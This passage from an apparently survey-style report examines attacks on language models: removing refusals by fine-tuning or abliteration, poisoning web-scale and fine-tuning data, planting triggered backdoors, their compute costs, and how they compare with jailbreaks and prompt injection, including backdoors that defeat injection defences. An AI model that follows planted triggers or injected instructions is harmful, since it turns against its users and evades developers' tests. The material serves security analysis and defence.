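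GRPO worked on models that refuse almost every harmful request, even though it can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. The training request was comparatively mild, and the models probably complied with it at least partly in some rollouts. The reward was also graded, so a partly compliant answer could score above a flat refusal and be reinforced.

An attack that destroyed a model's abilities along with its refusals would be of little use. Russinovich and colleagues therefore combined the two measures:

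$$\text{Overall score} = \text{ASR} \times \frac{\text{utility after the attack}}{\text{utility before it}}$$

where utility is the model's performance on six general benchmarks. A model that complied with 90% of harmful requests and kept 95% of its ability would score 0.86. The average was 79% after training on the single request and 81% after training on a larger set. For abliteration, an older technique that finds the internal direction associated with refusal and removes it from the model, the average was 69%. TwinBreak, which deletes parameters linked to safety, averaged 58%, but over fewer models because its code did not support all of them.

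The two methods were closer on gpt-oss-20b than those averages suggest. Abliteration had slightly higher success rates on three of the five safety benchmarks, at 96% to 98% compared with 91% to 96%. Training on the single request did much better on Sorry-Bench, at 93% compared with 70%, and on StrongREJECT, where its success rate was still only 46%, compared with 18% for abliteration. Its advantage on those two benchmarks was that it worked on a wider range of requests.

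Feng and colleagues compared harmful reinforcement learning with harmful SFT, using the same questions and the same amount of computation for both. The models trained by reinforcement learning were more likely to answer harmful questions and lost 25.2% less performance on ordinary tasks. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces, whereas SFT trains it to imitate text from elsewhere. On WMDP-Evil, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require specialist knowledge and reasoning, they report a 50.1% improvement over SFT. They later give the same number as unprotected models' gain from harmful reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which comparison the 50.1% refers to.

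#### Removing refusals and adding skill

The danger from a model that answers every question depends on how good its answers are. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI examined both their willingness to answer and the quality of their answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company acted as an attacker against gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI assumed an adversary with expertise in reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

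A further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance easily brought the refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Adding skill was harder. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, using some datasets that they say a novice probably could not have assembled. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, by one point on one of the four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. In separate tests run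 with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model and o3 performed about equally on average.

OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could, among other dangers, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach this level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, although the SecureBio tests gave some outside evidence. Wallace and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model with other open models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way, which they acknowledge underestimates what an attacker could get from those models.

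The study indicates that full access to the parameters reliably gives an attacker control over what the model is willing to do, but much less control over what it is able to do, because ability depends on the model's earlier training and on the attacker's data and skill. The study's reassuring conclusion applies only to gpt-oss-120b. A more capable open model would start from a higher level of ability once its refusals were gone.

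### How hard it is to reach the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data does not need write access to the weights, but this would make little practical difference if the data were guarded as well as the weights. Most poisoning studies do not examine how well the data is guarded, because they start with the poison already in the dataset.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set. They found two ways to do so with certainty, without guessing which pages a developer would collect.

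One attack exploits datasets that consist of links. The publisher of an image dataset may distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, both for legal reasons and to avoid storing hundreds of terabytes of images. Each user then downloads the images. Some of the domain names in the list expire, and anyone who buys one can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

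Replacing a much smaller number of images can be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. All 1,000 came from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. Earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker could change the captions, which was not possible in this scenario.

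They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the images, without serving any poisoned ones. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since added a check that downloaded content matches the original. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such check.

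The other method targets text, so it bears more directly on language models. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to the minute when it will reach a given article. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the process reaches the article stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site.

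Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could reach widely used training sources in 2023 with little money and no inside knowledge. They did not show that poisoned text would survive a language model developer's own filters. Olmo 3's filters, for example, removed about 96% of the documents collected. Wikipedia is a good target in this respect because developers value its quality.

Much less evidence exists about access to fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they concede that the practical feasibility is "less well studied". The use of contractors doesn't show how often malicious data would reach the training set.

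About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, or about 325 each if they shared the work equally. Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples to make a Llama model answer harmful questions after a trigger, so one dishonest contractor could have written enough for an attack of that size. The contractor could also have inserted the trigger, because contractors wrote most of the prompts in the demonstration set, although users supplied most of InstructGPT's prompts overall. A reviewer might still have noticed the same oddity in dozens of examples. The attacks on RLHF would have been far harder for one person to carry out because they needed about 2,100 flipped comparisons.

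Real cases of poisoning are harder to find than demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, which its new owner was using to show advertisements, and in the other they found nothing malicious. This evidence is limited because the search covered only two datasets, could detect only one method of poisoning, and took place before most current language models existed. An attacker who planted a backdoor would also have no reason to reveal it.

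Attacker-run fine-tuning, by contrast, is common and public. Wallace and colleagues note that people have released "uncensored" versions of many open models. For their comparison, Russinovich and colleagues downloaded abliterated models that others had already made. Some of the people who make these models have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals, but their work shows that people outside AI laboratories can remove safety training from downloaded weights.

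## What the attacks cost in computation

The computation an attacker needs depends on who runs the training. In data poisoning, the developer provides the compute for a model it would have trained anyway, so the attacker only has to produce the data and get it into the training set. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning has to provide everything, including the compute for runs that fail.

In the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues, the developer does almost all of the computation. An ordinary laptop could produce the attack's 250 documents, which end in random gibberish, almost instantly, but the developer has to train the largest model on 260 billion tokens.

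Two kinds of data poisoning take more computation by the attacker. Subliminal learning requires a copy of the base model to generate the examples, and a dishonest participant in decentralised reinforcement learning has to keep a copy running throughout training.

### Counting operations

The cost of training depends mainly on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$. In a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, processing a token means multiplying each parameter by some number and adding the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training also works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each intermediate value and on each parameter, and each of those two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The usual estimates are therefore

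$$C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2ND, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

These estimates leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which become important only for long texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, $N$ is the number of active parameters.

Take three cases. The first is supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, or 500,000 tokens in all:

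$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (5\times10^{5}) = 2.4\times10^{16}$$

The second is RLVR on the same size of model, with the settings that Guo and colleagues used for maths: 8,000 prompts, 8 rollouts for each and 5 passes. If a rollout averages 1,000 tokens, which is an assumption, the model generates 320 million tokens and then trains on them. Each token costs $2N$ to generate and $6N$ to train on, so the total is

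$$8 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (3.2\times10^{8}) \approx 2.0\times10^{19}$$

This takes about 850 times as much compute as the first case. The model generates 64,000 responses in each pass, whereas SFT trains on 1,000 existing ones.

The third is pretraining the largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.3\times10^{10}) \times (2.6\times10^{11}) \approx 2.0\times10^{22}$$

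### From operations to hours

Hu and colleagues report enough about their hardware to convert these counts into time. They pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model on 95.8 billion tokens in 4.5 days with 16 Nvidia H200 data-centre accelerators. Dividing $6ND$ by the total accelerator time gives about $3.7\times10^{14}$ operations per second for each H200. The same calculation gives nearly the same speed for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only $2.3\times10^{14}$ for their 0.6-billion-parameter model, because small models use the hardware less efficiently.

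For the price, Muhamed and colleagues put 76 hours on one H200 at $75 to $150, or roughly $1 to $2 an hour.

| | SFT | RLVR | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens | 500,000 | 320 million | 260 billion |
| Operations | $2.4\times10^{16}$ | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | $2.0\times10^{22}$ |
| Time on one H200 | 65 seconds | 15 hours | 15,200 hours |
| Cost at $1 to $2 an hour | 2 to 4 cents | $15 to $31 | $15,000 to $30,000 |

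At the same speed, the 250 poisoned documents would take the developer in the third case about a minute and a half on one H200.

The SFT estimate agrees reasonably well with a measured time. In their smaller refusal experiment, Muhamed and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 204 examples for 50 passes, and each run took about three minutes on an H200. If the examples averaged 100 tokens, the formula gives a little over two minutes. Real attacks of this kind use somewhat more data. Goel and colleagues removed refusals with 300 harmful examples and 20 passes. At 500 tokens an example, training an 8-billion-parameter model this way would take about six and a half minutes.

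### Why generation takes longer than the count suggests

The 15 hours for RLVR is close to a minimum, because an accelerator is much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. During training, the accelerator can process all of a response's tokens at once because the whole response already exists. When it generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the accelerator has to read every parameter from memory to produce one token for each response.

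An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter occupies 16 GB. An H200 can read about 4,800 GB a second, so it can read all the parameters at most 300 times a second. Generating one response at a time requires a full read for each token, which limits the H200 to 300 tokens a second, little more than 1% of the computing speed it reaches in training. The 320 million tokens of the RLVR case would then take about 300 hours, whereas the same operations at training speed would take less than four.

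Developers reduce this waste by generating many responses at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for each response. But the hardware also has to store and reread intermediate results for every response in progress, which limits how many fit in memory. Responses differ in length, so some hardware may sit idle until the longest is finished.

Generating text took most of the time even in small experiments. In the short Llama runs by Muhamed and colleagues, training on 10,200 examples (counting repeats) and measuring the loss took about 3 minutes. Having the trained model also answer only a hundred or so test prompts brought the total to about 10 minutes.

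A real reinforcement learning run can take far more accelerator time than the formula predicts, as the GRPO stage run by Hu and colleagues did. They used 200 tasks, 16 rollouts per task and 10 passes, or at least 32,000 rollouts, and trained on each batch of rollouts four times. At 1,000 tokens per rollout, the formula gives about two and a half hours on one H200 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The stage took nine hours on four H200s, or 36 accelerator-hours. The 0.6-billion-parameter model took almost as long, eight hours on four, with less than a sixth of the arithmetic, so arithmetic was clearly not the main constraint. Part of the time probably went on running the agent's shell commands to score them.

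If each rollout took as long, the RLVR case would take 360 hours and cost $360 to $720. Maths answers are quicker to check than shell commands, so the true time is probably between the 15 hours in the table and 360 hours. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, the developer pays for this computation.

### Memory

An attacker with plenty of time still needs hardware that can hold the model. Full fine-tuning with Adam or AdamW, the usual optimisers, commonly stores five numbers for every parameter:

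- the parameter itself at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the parameter at 32 bits, so that small updates are not lost to rounding (4 bytes)
- two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which set the size of each step (8 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, which leaves little room for activations, the intermediate values needed to compute gradients. Discarding some activations and recomputing them later saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Hu and colleagues did this in pretraining, and also split the optimiser state across their accelerators instead of keeping a full copy on each.

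LoRA avoids most of this memory use because the original parameters stay fixed and need no gradients, higher-precision copies or running averages. Muhamed and colleagues added rank-16 adapters to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of their Llama model, for a total of about 42 million trainable parameters, or 0.5% of the model. The adapters take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and the fixed parameters take 16 GB.

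LoRA saves much less arithmetic. Training still runs the whole network forwards and backpropagates through it to reach the adapters. It skips only the gradients of the fixed parameters, which reduces the total from about $6ND$ to about $4ND$ floating-point operations.

Quantisation stores the fixed parameters less precisely. At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters take 4 GB, plus a small amount for the scaling factors that convert them back to ordinary numbers. With adapters, the total is about 5 GB before activations, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

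Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from 2026, is among the largest, with a trillion parameters. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 32 billion that are active, but all trillion have to be in memory because any token may need any of them.

| Memory before activations | 8-billion-parameter Llama | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Fixed parameters at 16 bits, with LoRA | About 17 GB | 2,000 GB, plus the adapter |
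| Fixed parameters at 4 bits, with LoRA | About 5 GB | 500 GB, plus the adapter |
| H200s needed for full fine-tuning | 1, with little to spare | At least 114 |
| H200s needed with 4-bit LoRA | 1, mostly empty | At least 4 |

These figures follow from the sizes of the models and the number of bytes per parameter. Actual requirements are higher, especially with long examples.

Muhamed and colleagues avoided having to hold the model in their own memory by using the Tinker service, which keeps the model on its own hardware and trains a LoRA adapter. A run with 202 examples and 10 passes took about ten minutes of accelerator time. If the examples averaged 100 tokens, it required slightly less arithmetic than the three-minute Llama run. For someone with a small dataset, then, the obstacle to changing a very large model is memory, and a fine-tuning service removes that obstacle.

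Preference training and reinforcement learning can require memory for additional models. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, which adds 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. In addition to the frozen copy, PPO uses a reward model and a critic. If both are the same size as the language model and the critic is fully trained, the total reaches 288 GB. GRPO has no critic, and with LoRA the program can recover the starting model by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy. These reductions in memory make reinforcement learning possible for attackers with modest hardware, although generation remains slow.

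### The cost of preparing poison

Random gibberish takes almost no computation to produce, but more persuasive poison takes some. Hu and colleagues needed about 100 million tokens of varied technical prose for their main attack. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, list 20 subject areas with 500 topics each, then write about every topic in 50 styles, such as a changelog or a forum answer, for a total of 500,000 combinations of topic and style.

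An attacker could use an open model instead. Generating 100 million tokens with a model that has 32 billion active parameters takes $6.4\times10^{18}$ operations, or about five hours at the H200's training speed. Even if generation were 20 times slower, it would need fewer than 100 accelerator-hours and cost less than $200. The developer used about 1,830 accelerator-hours to train the 4-billion-parameter agent, 94% of them for pretraining.

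The attacker can also test the poison before using it, as Guo and colleagues did by trying their prompts on substitute models. Suppose an attacker tests 2,000 candidates on models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, sampling eight 1,000-token responses per candidate from each model. This takes $7.7\times10^{17}$ operations, about 4% of the developer's RLVR run. The numbers of candidates and samples are assumptions, but several times as many would still take a modest amount of computation, since the attacker only generates responses and doesn't train on them.

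Testing SFT poison usually means fine-tuning a model on each candidate set. Muhamed and colleagues showed that the choice of examples can decide whether an attack works. They trained a small language model to predict which sets would succeed and tested the most promising ones. They say the predictor learns from a few hundred fine-tuning runs, and it usually started with 500, but the main results for Llama used 1,500 runs per backdoor once they had refined the search. The table compares their method with a simpler one that tests random sets and keeps the best. The hours are the number of runs multiplied by the reported time per run.

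| Target | Fine-tuning runs | Time per run | Accelerator-hours | Best random set | Set chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | About 370 | 1 minute | 6 | About 44% | 68% |
| Llama, 8 billion (average of three backdoors) | 1,500 each | 3 minutes | 75 each | 56% | 77% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, shell commands | 1,200 | 5 to 7 minutes | 100 to 140 | 47% | 67% |
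| Qwen3, 4 billion, shopping agent | 750 | 36 minutes | 450 | 84% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2.5, through a service | 200 | 10 minutes | 33 | 46% | 72% |

Sixteen H200s could complete the search for one Llama backdoor in five and a half hours. The shopping agent needed the most computation because each run updated every parameter, used longer examples and tested the agent in a simulated shop. It also gained the least from the method, although even the 84% came from testing hundreds of random sets.

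An attacker can save computation by first testing data sets on a shorter version of the developer's training. Full-size Llama runs took 40 minutes each, so 1,500 of them would have needed 1,000 hours. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained the predictor on three-minute runs, then tested only about ten sets at full size. This took roughly 80 hours and raised average success to 69%. Testing 120 random sets at full size took the same amount of computation and gave 52%.

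A few hundred dollars is therefore enough for the search, as Muhamed and colleagues argue. But in their experiments they assume that the attacker can train the same model on the developer's clean data, and an outside supplier would often have to guess the model, the data, or both. The search is most useful to an attacker who can add only a handful of examples, since one who can add more doesn't need it.

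Testing pretraining poison is much more expensive, because a realistic trial requires pretraining a model. One complete run of the 4-billion-parameter pipeline that Hu and colleagues built would take about 1,830 accelerator-hours and cost $1,800 to $3,700 at $1 to $2 an hour. Their results varied so much between runs that an attacker would learn little from a single trial. A trial with the 0.6-billion-parameter model would take only about 490 accelerator-hours, but the backdoor hardly worked at that size, so an attacker who tested on it might discard poison that would succeed in a larger model.

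### Where computation is a barrier

Computation hardly limits an attacker who poisons someone else's data; the attacker's difficulty is getting the data accepted. The developer pays for the training run, so a larger one adds to the attacker's costs only if the attack needs more poisoned examples.

The computation needed also does little to stop someone from removing the refusals of a small open model, which takes minutes on one accelerator. Qi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents to do the same to a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. To attack a model with a trillion parameters, someone needs either a fine-tuning service that offers it or several rented accelerators. Eight H200s have more than enough memory to hold Kimi-K2.5 at 4 bits, and would cost $8 to $16 an hour at the same rental prices.

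Computation matters more when the attacker wants to teach a model difficult skills, which may take long reinforcement learning runs, many failed attempts and data that is hard to collect. For its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions of dollars. One million dollars would buy at least 500,000 H200-hours, enough computation for more than 30,000 runs like the RLVR case. Adding skill still proved hard, so data and expertise are also limits.

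Pretraining a model to plant a backdoor is expensive and rarely makes sense, since an attacker can poison another developer's corpus or fine-tune an existing open model. Researchers who study the poisoning of pretraining data, however, have to pretrain models themselves. By the $6ND$ formula, the 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained took about $2.5\times10^{23}$ operations, or 190,000 H200-hours. Training one 7-billion-parameter model on the 5.93 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would take about the same amount, which helps explain why nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

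## How the threat differs from attacks on a deployed model

An attacker can often make a deployed model misbehave just by giving it the right text. The danger that poisoning adds depends on how well these inference-time attacks work and what they can't do.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer that safety training taught the model to withhold. The oldest method is to insert the request into a handwritten template, such as a fictional setting or an unusual encoding. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods with 200 harmful requests on five models from 2024 and 2025. On average, one set of eight templates succeeded on 90.7% of the requests and another set of eight on 24.1%. The second set never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b.

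In an automated jailbreak, a program searches for a prompt that works, so a person doesn't have to write one. The simplest programs repeatedly make random changes to a request and resubmit it. Others give the refusal to a second language model, which rewrites the prompt. A third method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the request and uses gradients to find token substitutions that make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GCG that compares 128 candidate strings at each step.

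GCG needs the model's weights, so an inference-time attack can require more access than data poisoning does. An attacker can search for strings that work on an open model and try them on a closed one, but they may not transfer well. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used strings found on one open model against another, Qwen3-8B, only 15% of requests succeeded within ten steps.

In prompt injection, the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction.

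The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database to treat the form's input as data. A language model has no equivalent setting, because it receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can make the attack less likely to work by marking the CV as data and training the model to ignore instructions in it, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule the attack out.

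### The two threats compared

| | Training-time attack | Inference-time attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | The text the model processes |
| When the attacker acts | Before or between uses, perhaps months before any harm | During use, or earlier by leaving text for the model to find |
| What the attacker must know | Which data the developer will collect, or which files people will install; sometimes the base model | How to reach the model, or what it will read; for gradient search, the weights of that model or a similar one |
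| Who is affected | Potentially everyone who uses that copy or a descendant of it | One conversation, or everyone whose model reads the same text |
| How long it lasts | Until retraining removes it or someone replaces the model | Until the text leaves the context, though a saved note can return for months |
| How to repair it | Return to a clean copy, or train the behaviour away | Remove the text, block the prompt or limit what the model can do |
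| Where someone could notice it | Training data, tests of the finished model, its actions in use | Prompts and retrieved documents, logs, the model's actions in use |

Poisoning can work even when the attacker knows little about the model. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know the model's architecture, training recipe or conversation format, and their backdoor still reached the finished agent. Prompt injection also involves guesswork, since an injected instruction is useless if it calls for a tool the agent doesn't have.

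Attacks on deployed models can also reach widely. Thousands of agents may read one popular web page, and text injected into it can include an instruction to pass the same text on to other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through an invented example with two groups of agents. Within either group alone, each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the message would die out. Messages between the groups raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, which is enough for the spread to continue without any change to a model's parameters.

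The two threats differ most in what it takes to repair the damage. A developer who has a clean copy of the model can remove a backdoor completely by going back to it. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there may be no clean copy, and making one would mean pretraining again. Deleting a web page that contains injected instructions is much easier, but it leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next one.

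An attacker who uses prompts also risks being seen while practising. David C expects that most attackers will have to refine their injections, and that failed tool calls in a system's logs could reveal the early attempts. Someone preparing poisoned data can practise on a private copy of a similar model, where the target model's developer can't see the failures.

### When training becomes cheaper than prompting

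Most of the cost of a training-time attack comes before its first use. With an automated jailbreak, the attacker usually has to search again for each new request. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of training, $u$ the cost of each answer from the altered model, and $v$ the cost of each successful jailbreak. Training becomes cheaper once the number of answers exceeds

$$n^* = \frac{F}{v-u}$$

Suppose an attacker has downloaded an 8-billion-parameter model and wants answers to many different harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on 300 examples of 500 tokens each, for 20 passes, takes about 144,000 trillion operations. Each 300-token answer then takes 4.8 trillion operations, assuming for simplicity that the altered model never refuses.

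Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three jailbreak attacks used on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to succeed on half of the requests. The figures are averages over all requests, including failures, so the computation per success is at most twice the average. The table uses this upper limit for the jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Trillion operations per request | Trillion operations per success, at most | Answers before training is cheaper |
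|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten templates | 25.7 | 51.4 | About 3,100 |
| Rewriting by another model | 72.4 | 144.8 | About 1,030 |
| Gradient search | 503.6 | 1,007.2 | About 145 |

A smaller fine-tuning attack would need far fewer successes before it used less total compute than the templates. Training on ten examples for five passes made Llama 2 give the most harmful kind of answer half the time. At 500 tokens an example, the same training would take 1,200 trillion operations on the 8-billion-parameter model. Even if half of the altered model's answers were useless, the attack would use less total compute than the templates after about 29 successes.

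These numbers are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation used by a second model that judges each answer. By their formula and typical text lengths, one attempt and its check would take at least 31 trillion operations, more than the 25.7 trillion they report for templates. The judge accounts for most of those operations, and an attacker who read the answers wouldn't need it. Without the judge, templates would take little more computation per answer than the altered model, and the break-even point would be far higher.

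The larger training run would cost only 11 to 22 cents at the rental prices used earlier, so the attacker's time and, when the model belongs to someone else, the risk of being caught matter more. The provider can see every call and may suspend the account. He and colleagues therefore count calls to the target model, with a limit of 100 per request. The most efficient automated method averaged 3.9 calls and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, or about 4 calls per success. The least efficient averaged 80.4 calls and succeeded on 27.7%, or about 290 calls per success. The efficient method saves calls partly by using more computation in its own rewriting model.

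The usual contrast in effort does not hold for a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. Like a training-time attack, it takes a lot of work to develop and little to reuse. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. They are getting harder to find, at least for some models and subjects. For biological misuse, the expert time required rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly describes the institute's results as an increase from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Several hours is still not much time, but the provider can block a jailbreak once it becomes known, whereas nobody can recall a fine-tuned copy of an open model.

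### Attacks that use both

A backdoor with a rare trigger does nothing until the trigger appears in the model's input, so the attacker may have to both poison the data and later deliver the trigger. Hu and colleagues tested delivery by placing their trigger, a rare string of punctuation marks, in material such as ticket excerpts and log files. It worked about equally well at a random position in the request.

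Delivering a trigger is easier than ordinary prompt injection in one respect, because the text only has to appear in the model's input and doesn't have to be convincing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, used this to defeat models hardened against prompt injection. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples by inserting a second, harmless instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase and pairing the prompt with a response that followed the inserted instruction instead of the original one.

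They then used two published methods to train the models to resist injected instructions. StruQ uses SFT to train models on the correct response, while SecAlign uses DPO to train them to prefer that response to one that follows the injection. The table shows how often the models followed an injected phishing instruction. Each ordinary figure is for the most successful of five prompt injection methods.

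| Model | Injection | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Ordinary | 100% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | With the trigger | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 71.2% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | With the trigger | 100% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary | 100% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | With the trigger | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |

SecAlign stopped almost all ordinary injections but had little effect on the backdoor. This is probably because its training examples contain injected instructions but not the trigger, so the model learns to ignore injected instructions in general without weakening its response to the trigger. A developer who tested only ordinary injections would conclude that the defence had worked.

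The poisoned examples contain nothing harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would pass them. But each of the 2,000 examples contains the same odd phrase twice, which a search for repeated text might find. The attacker still has to get the trigger and the malicious instruction into something the model reads.

A trigger that occurs naturally, such as Hu and colleagues' file paths, removes this last step because the victim's own request activates the backdoor. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's paths. After SFT, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% with paths absent from the poison and 92.2% with paths that appeared in it.

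An attacker who uses a natural trigger instead of a rare string gives up some control. They can choose when to use a rare string and against whom, but a natural trigger activates whenever its words come up, including during the developer's own tests.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that someone other than the person who planted a backdoor could discover its trigger and use it long afterwards. Deleting an email that contained the trigger would stop that incident but leave the backdoor in the model. The paper found no publicly documented case, as of 5 August 2026, of an attack that progressed from a dormant implant to coordinated damage across many agents, although researchers have demonstrated the parts separately.

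### Why prompt-based attacks are more practical

An attacker who writes prompts can usually see whether a prompt works and try again within seconds. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to collect them, without knowing whether the pages survived filtering. Even then, success can depend on chance, as it did for the hidden upload backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted.

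Prompt-based attacks are also much better documented outside the laboratory. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection in working systems, and that the security organisation OWASP ranks it first among the risks of building applications on language models. In its discussion of predictive systems, NIST (2025) describes poisoning as "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over the training process. Its chapter on generative AI, however, says that poisoning may be practical because corrupting a relatively small share of the data can be enough.

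Poisoning is easiest when a system keeps learning from what the public sends it, because attackers then need no more access than ordinary users have. This was true in the real cases NIST lists. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after users began to corrupt it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. Most language models can be poisoned this way only if the developer later trains on users' conversations or ratings.

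### Why a poisoned model could do more damage

A successful poisoning attack with a natural trigger can affect users even when neither their requests nor the documents the agent reads contain anything malicious, so a filter on the model's inputs would have nothing malicious to detect. Ordinary tests may also miss the attack. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

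A backdoor can also make many agents fail at once, because every agent that runs the same backdoored model can respond to the same trigger. Organisations often plan for only one computer or employee to fail at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that if those agents can also alter backups, the damage may extend to the systems an organisation would use to recover. A widely read malicious page could also cause simultaneous failures, but only in agents that read it and follow its instructions.

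In both kinds of attack, the harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot with no tools can give a user false or dangerous text, but an agent with access to passwords and a command line can do much more harm, whether the attacker poisoned its training data or put instructions in an email it reads.

### Which deployments face which threat

For a public chatbot with secret weights, jailbreaks are a more practical threat than training-time attacks, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it. If an open model would serve the attacker's purpose equally well, fine-tuning it avoids the provider's monitoring and may soon take less work than a jailbreak. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails or browses the web, prompt injection is the more immediate concern, especially if the assistant can also send messages or spend money. Attackers can put instructions in the emails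 or web pages it reads, so they have little reason to corrupt its training.

Outsiders have few ways to get text in front of an agent that works only on a company's internal files, so planting a backdoor with a natural trigger may be easier than attacking the agent through its inputs. The risk of a backdoor is greater if the company fine-tunes on data from outside suppliers or installs adapters from public sites. A developer whose model runs in thousands of organisations has more reason to worry about poisoning than any one of its customers does, because a single compromised training run could reach them all.

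## Defences and what each can see

A developer that trains its own model can inspect the data, control the training run and test the result. Someone who downloads a finished model has only its weights, and a customer of a hosted model sees only its outputs. An attack may leave obvious traces in the data but none in the outputs, or the reverse.

### The training data

Source tracking means recording where each example came from and checking that nobody has changed it since. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. This would stop the attack through expired domain names that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, because a substituted image would no longer match its hash. Li and colleagues call for digital signatures that show who published an adapter, but they did not test them. A hash or a signature can't show that the original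 author was honest. Source tracking is more useful after someone discovers an attack, when the developer can find everything else the same contributor supplied.
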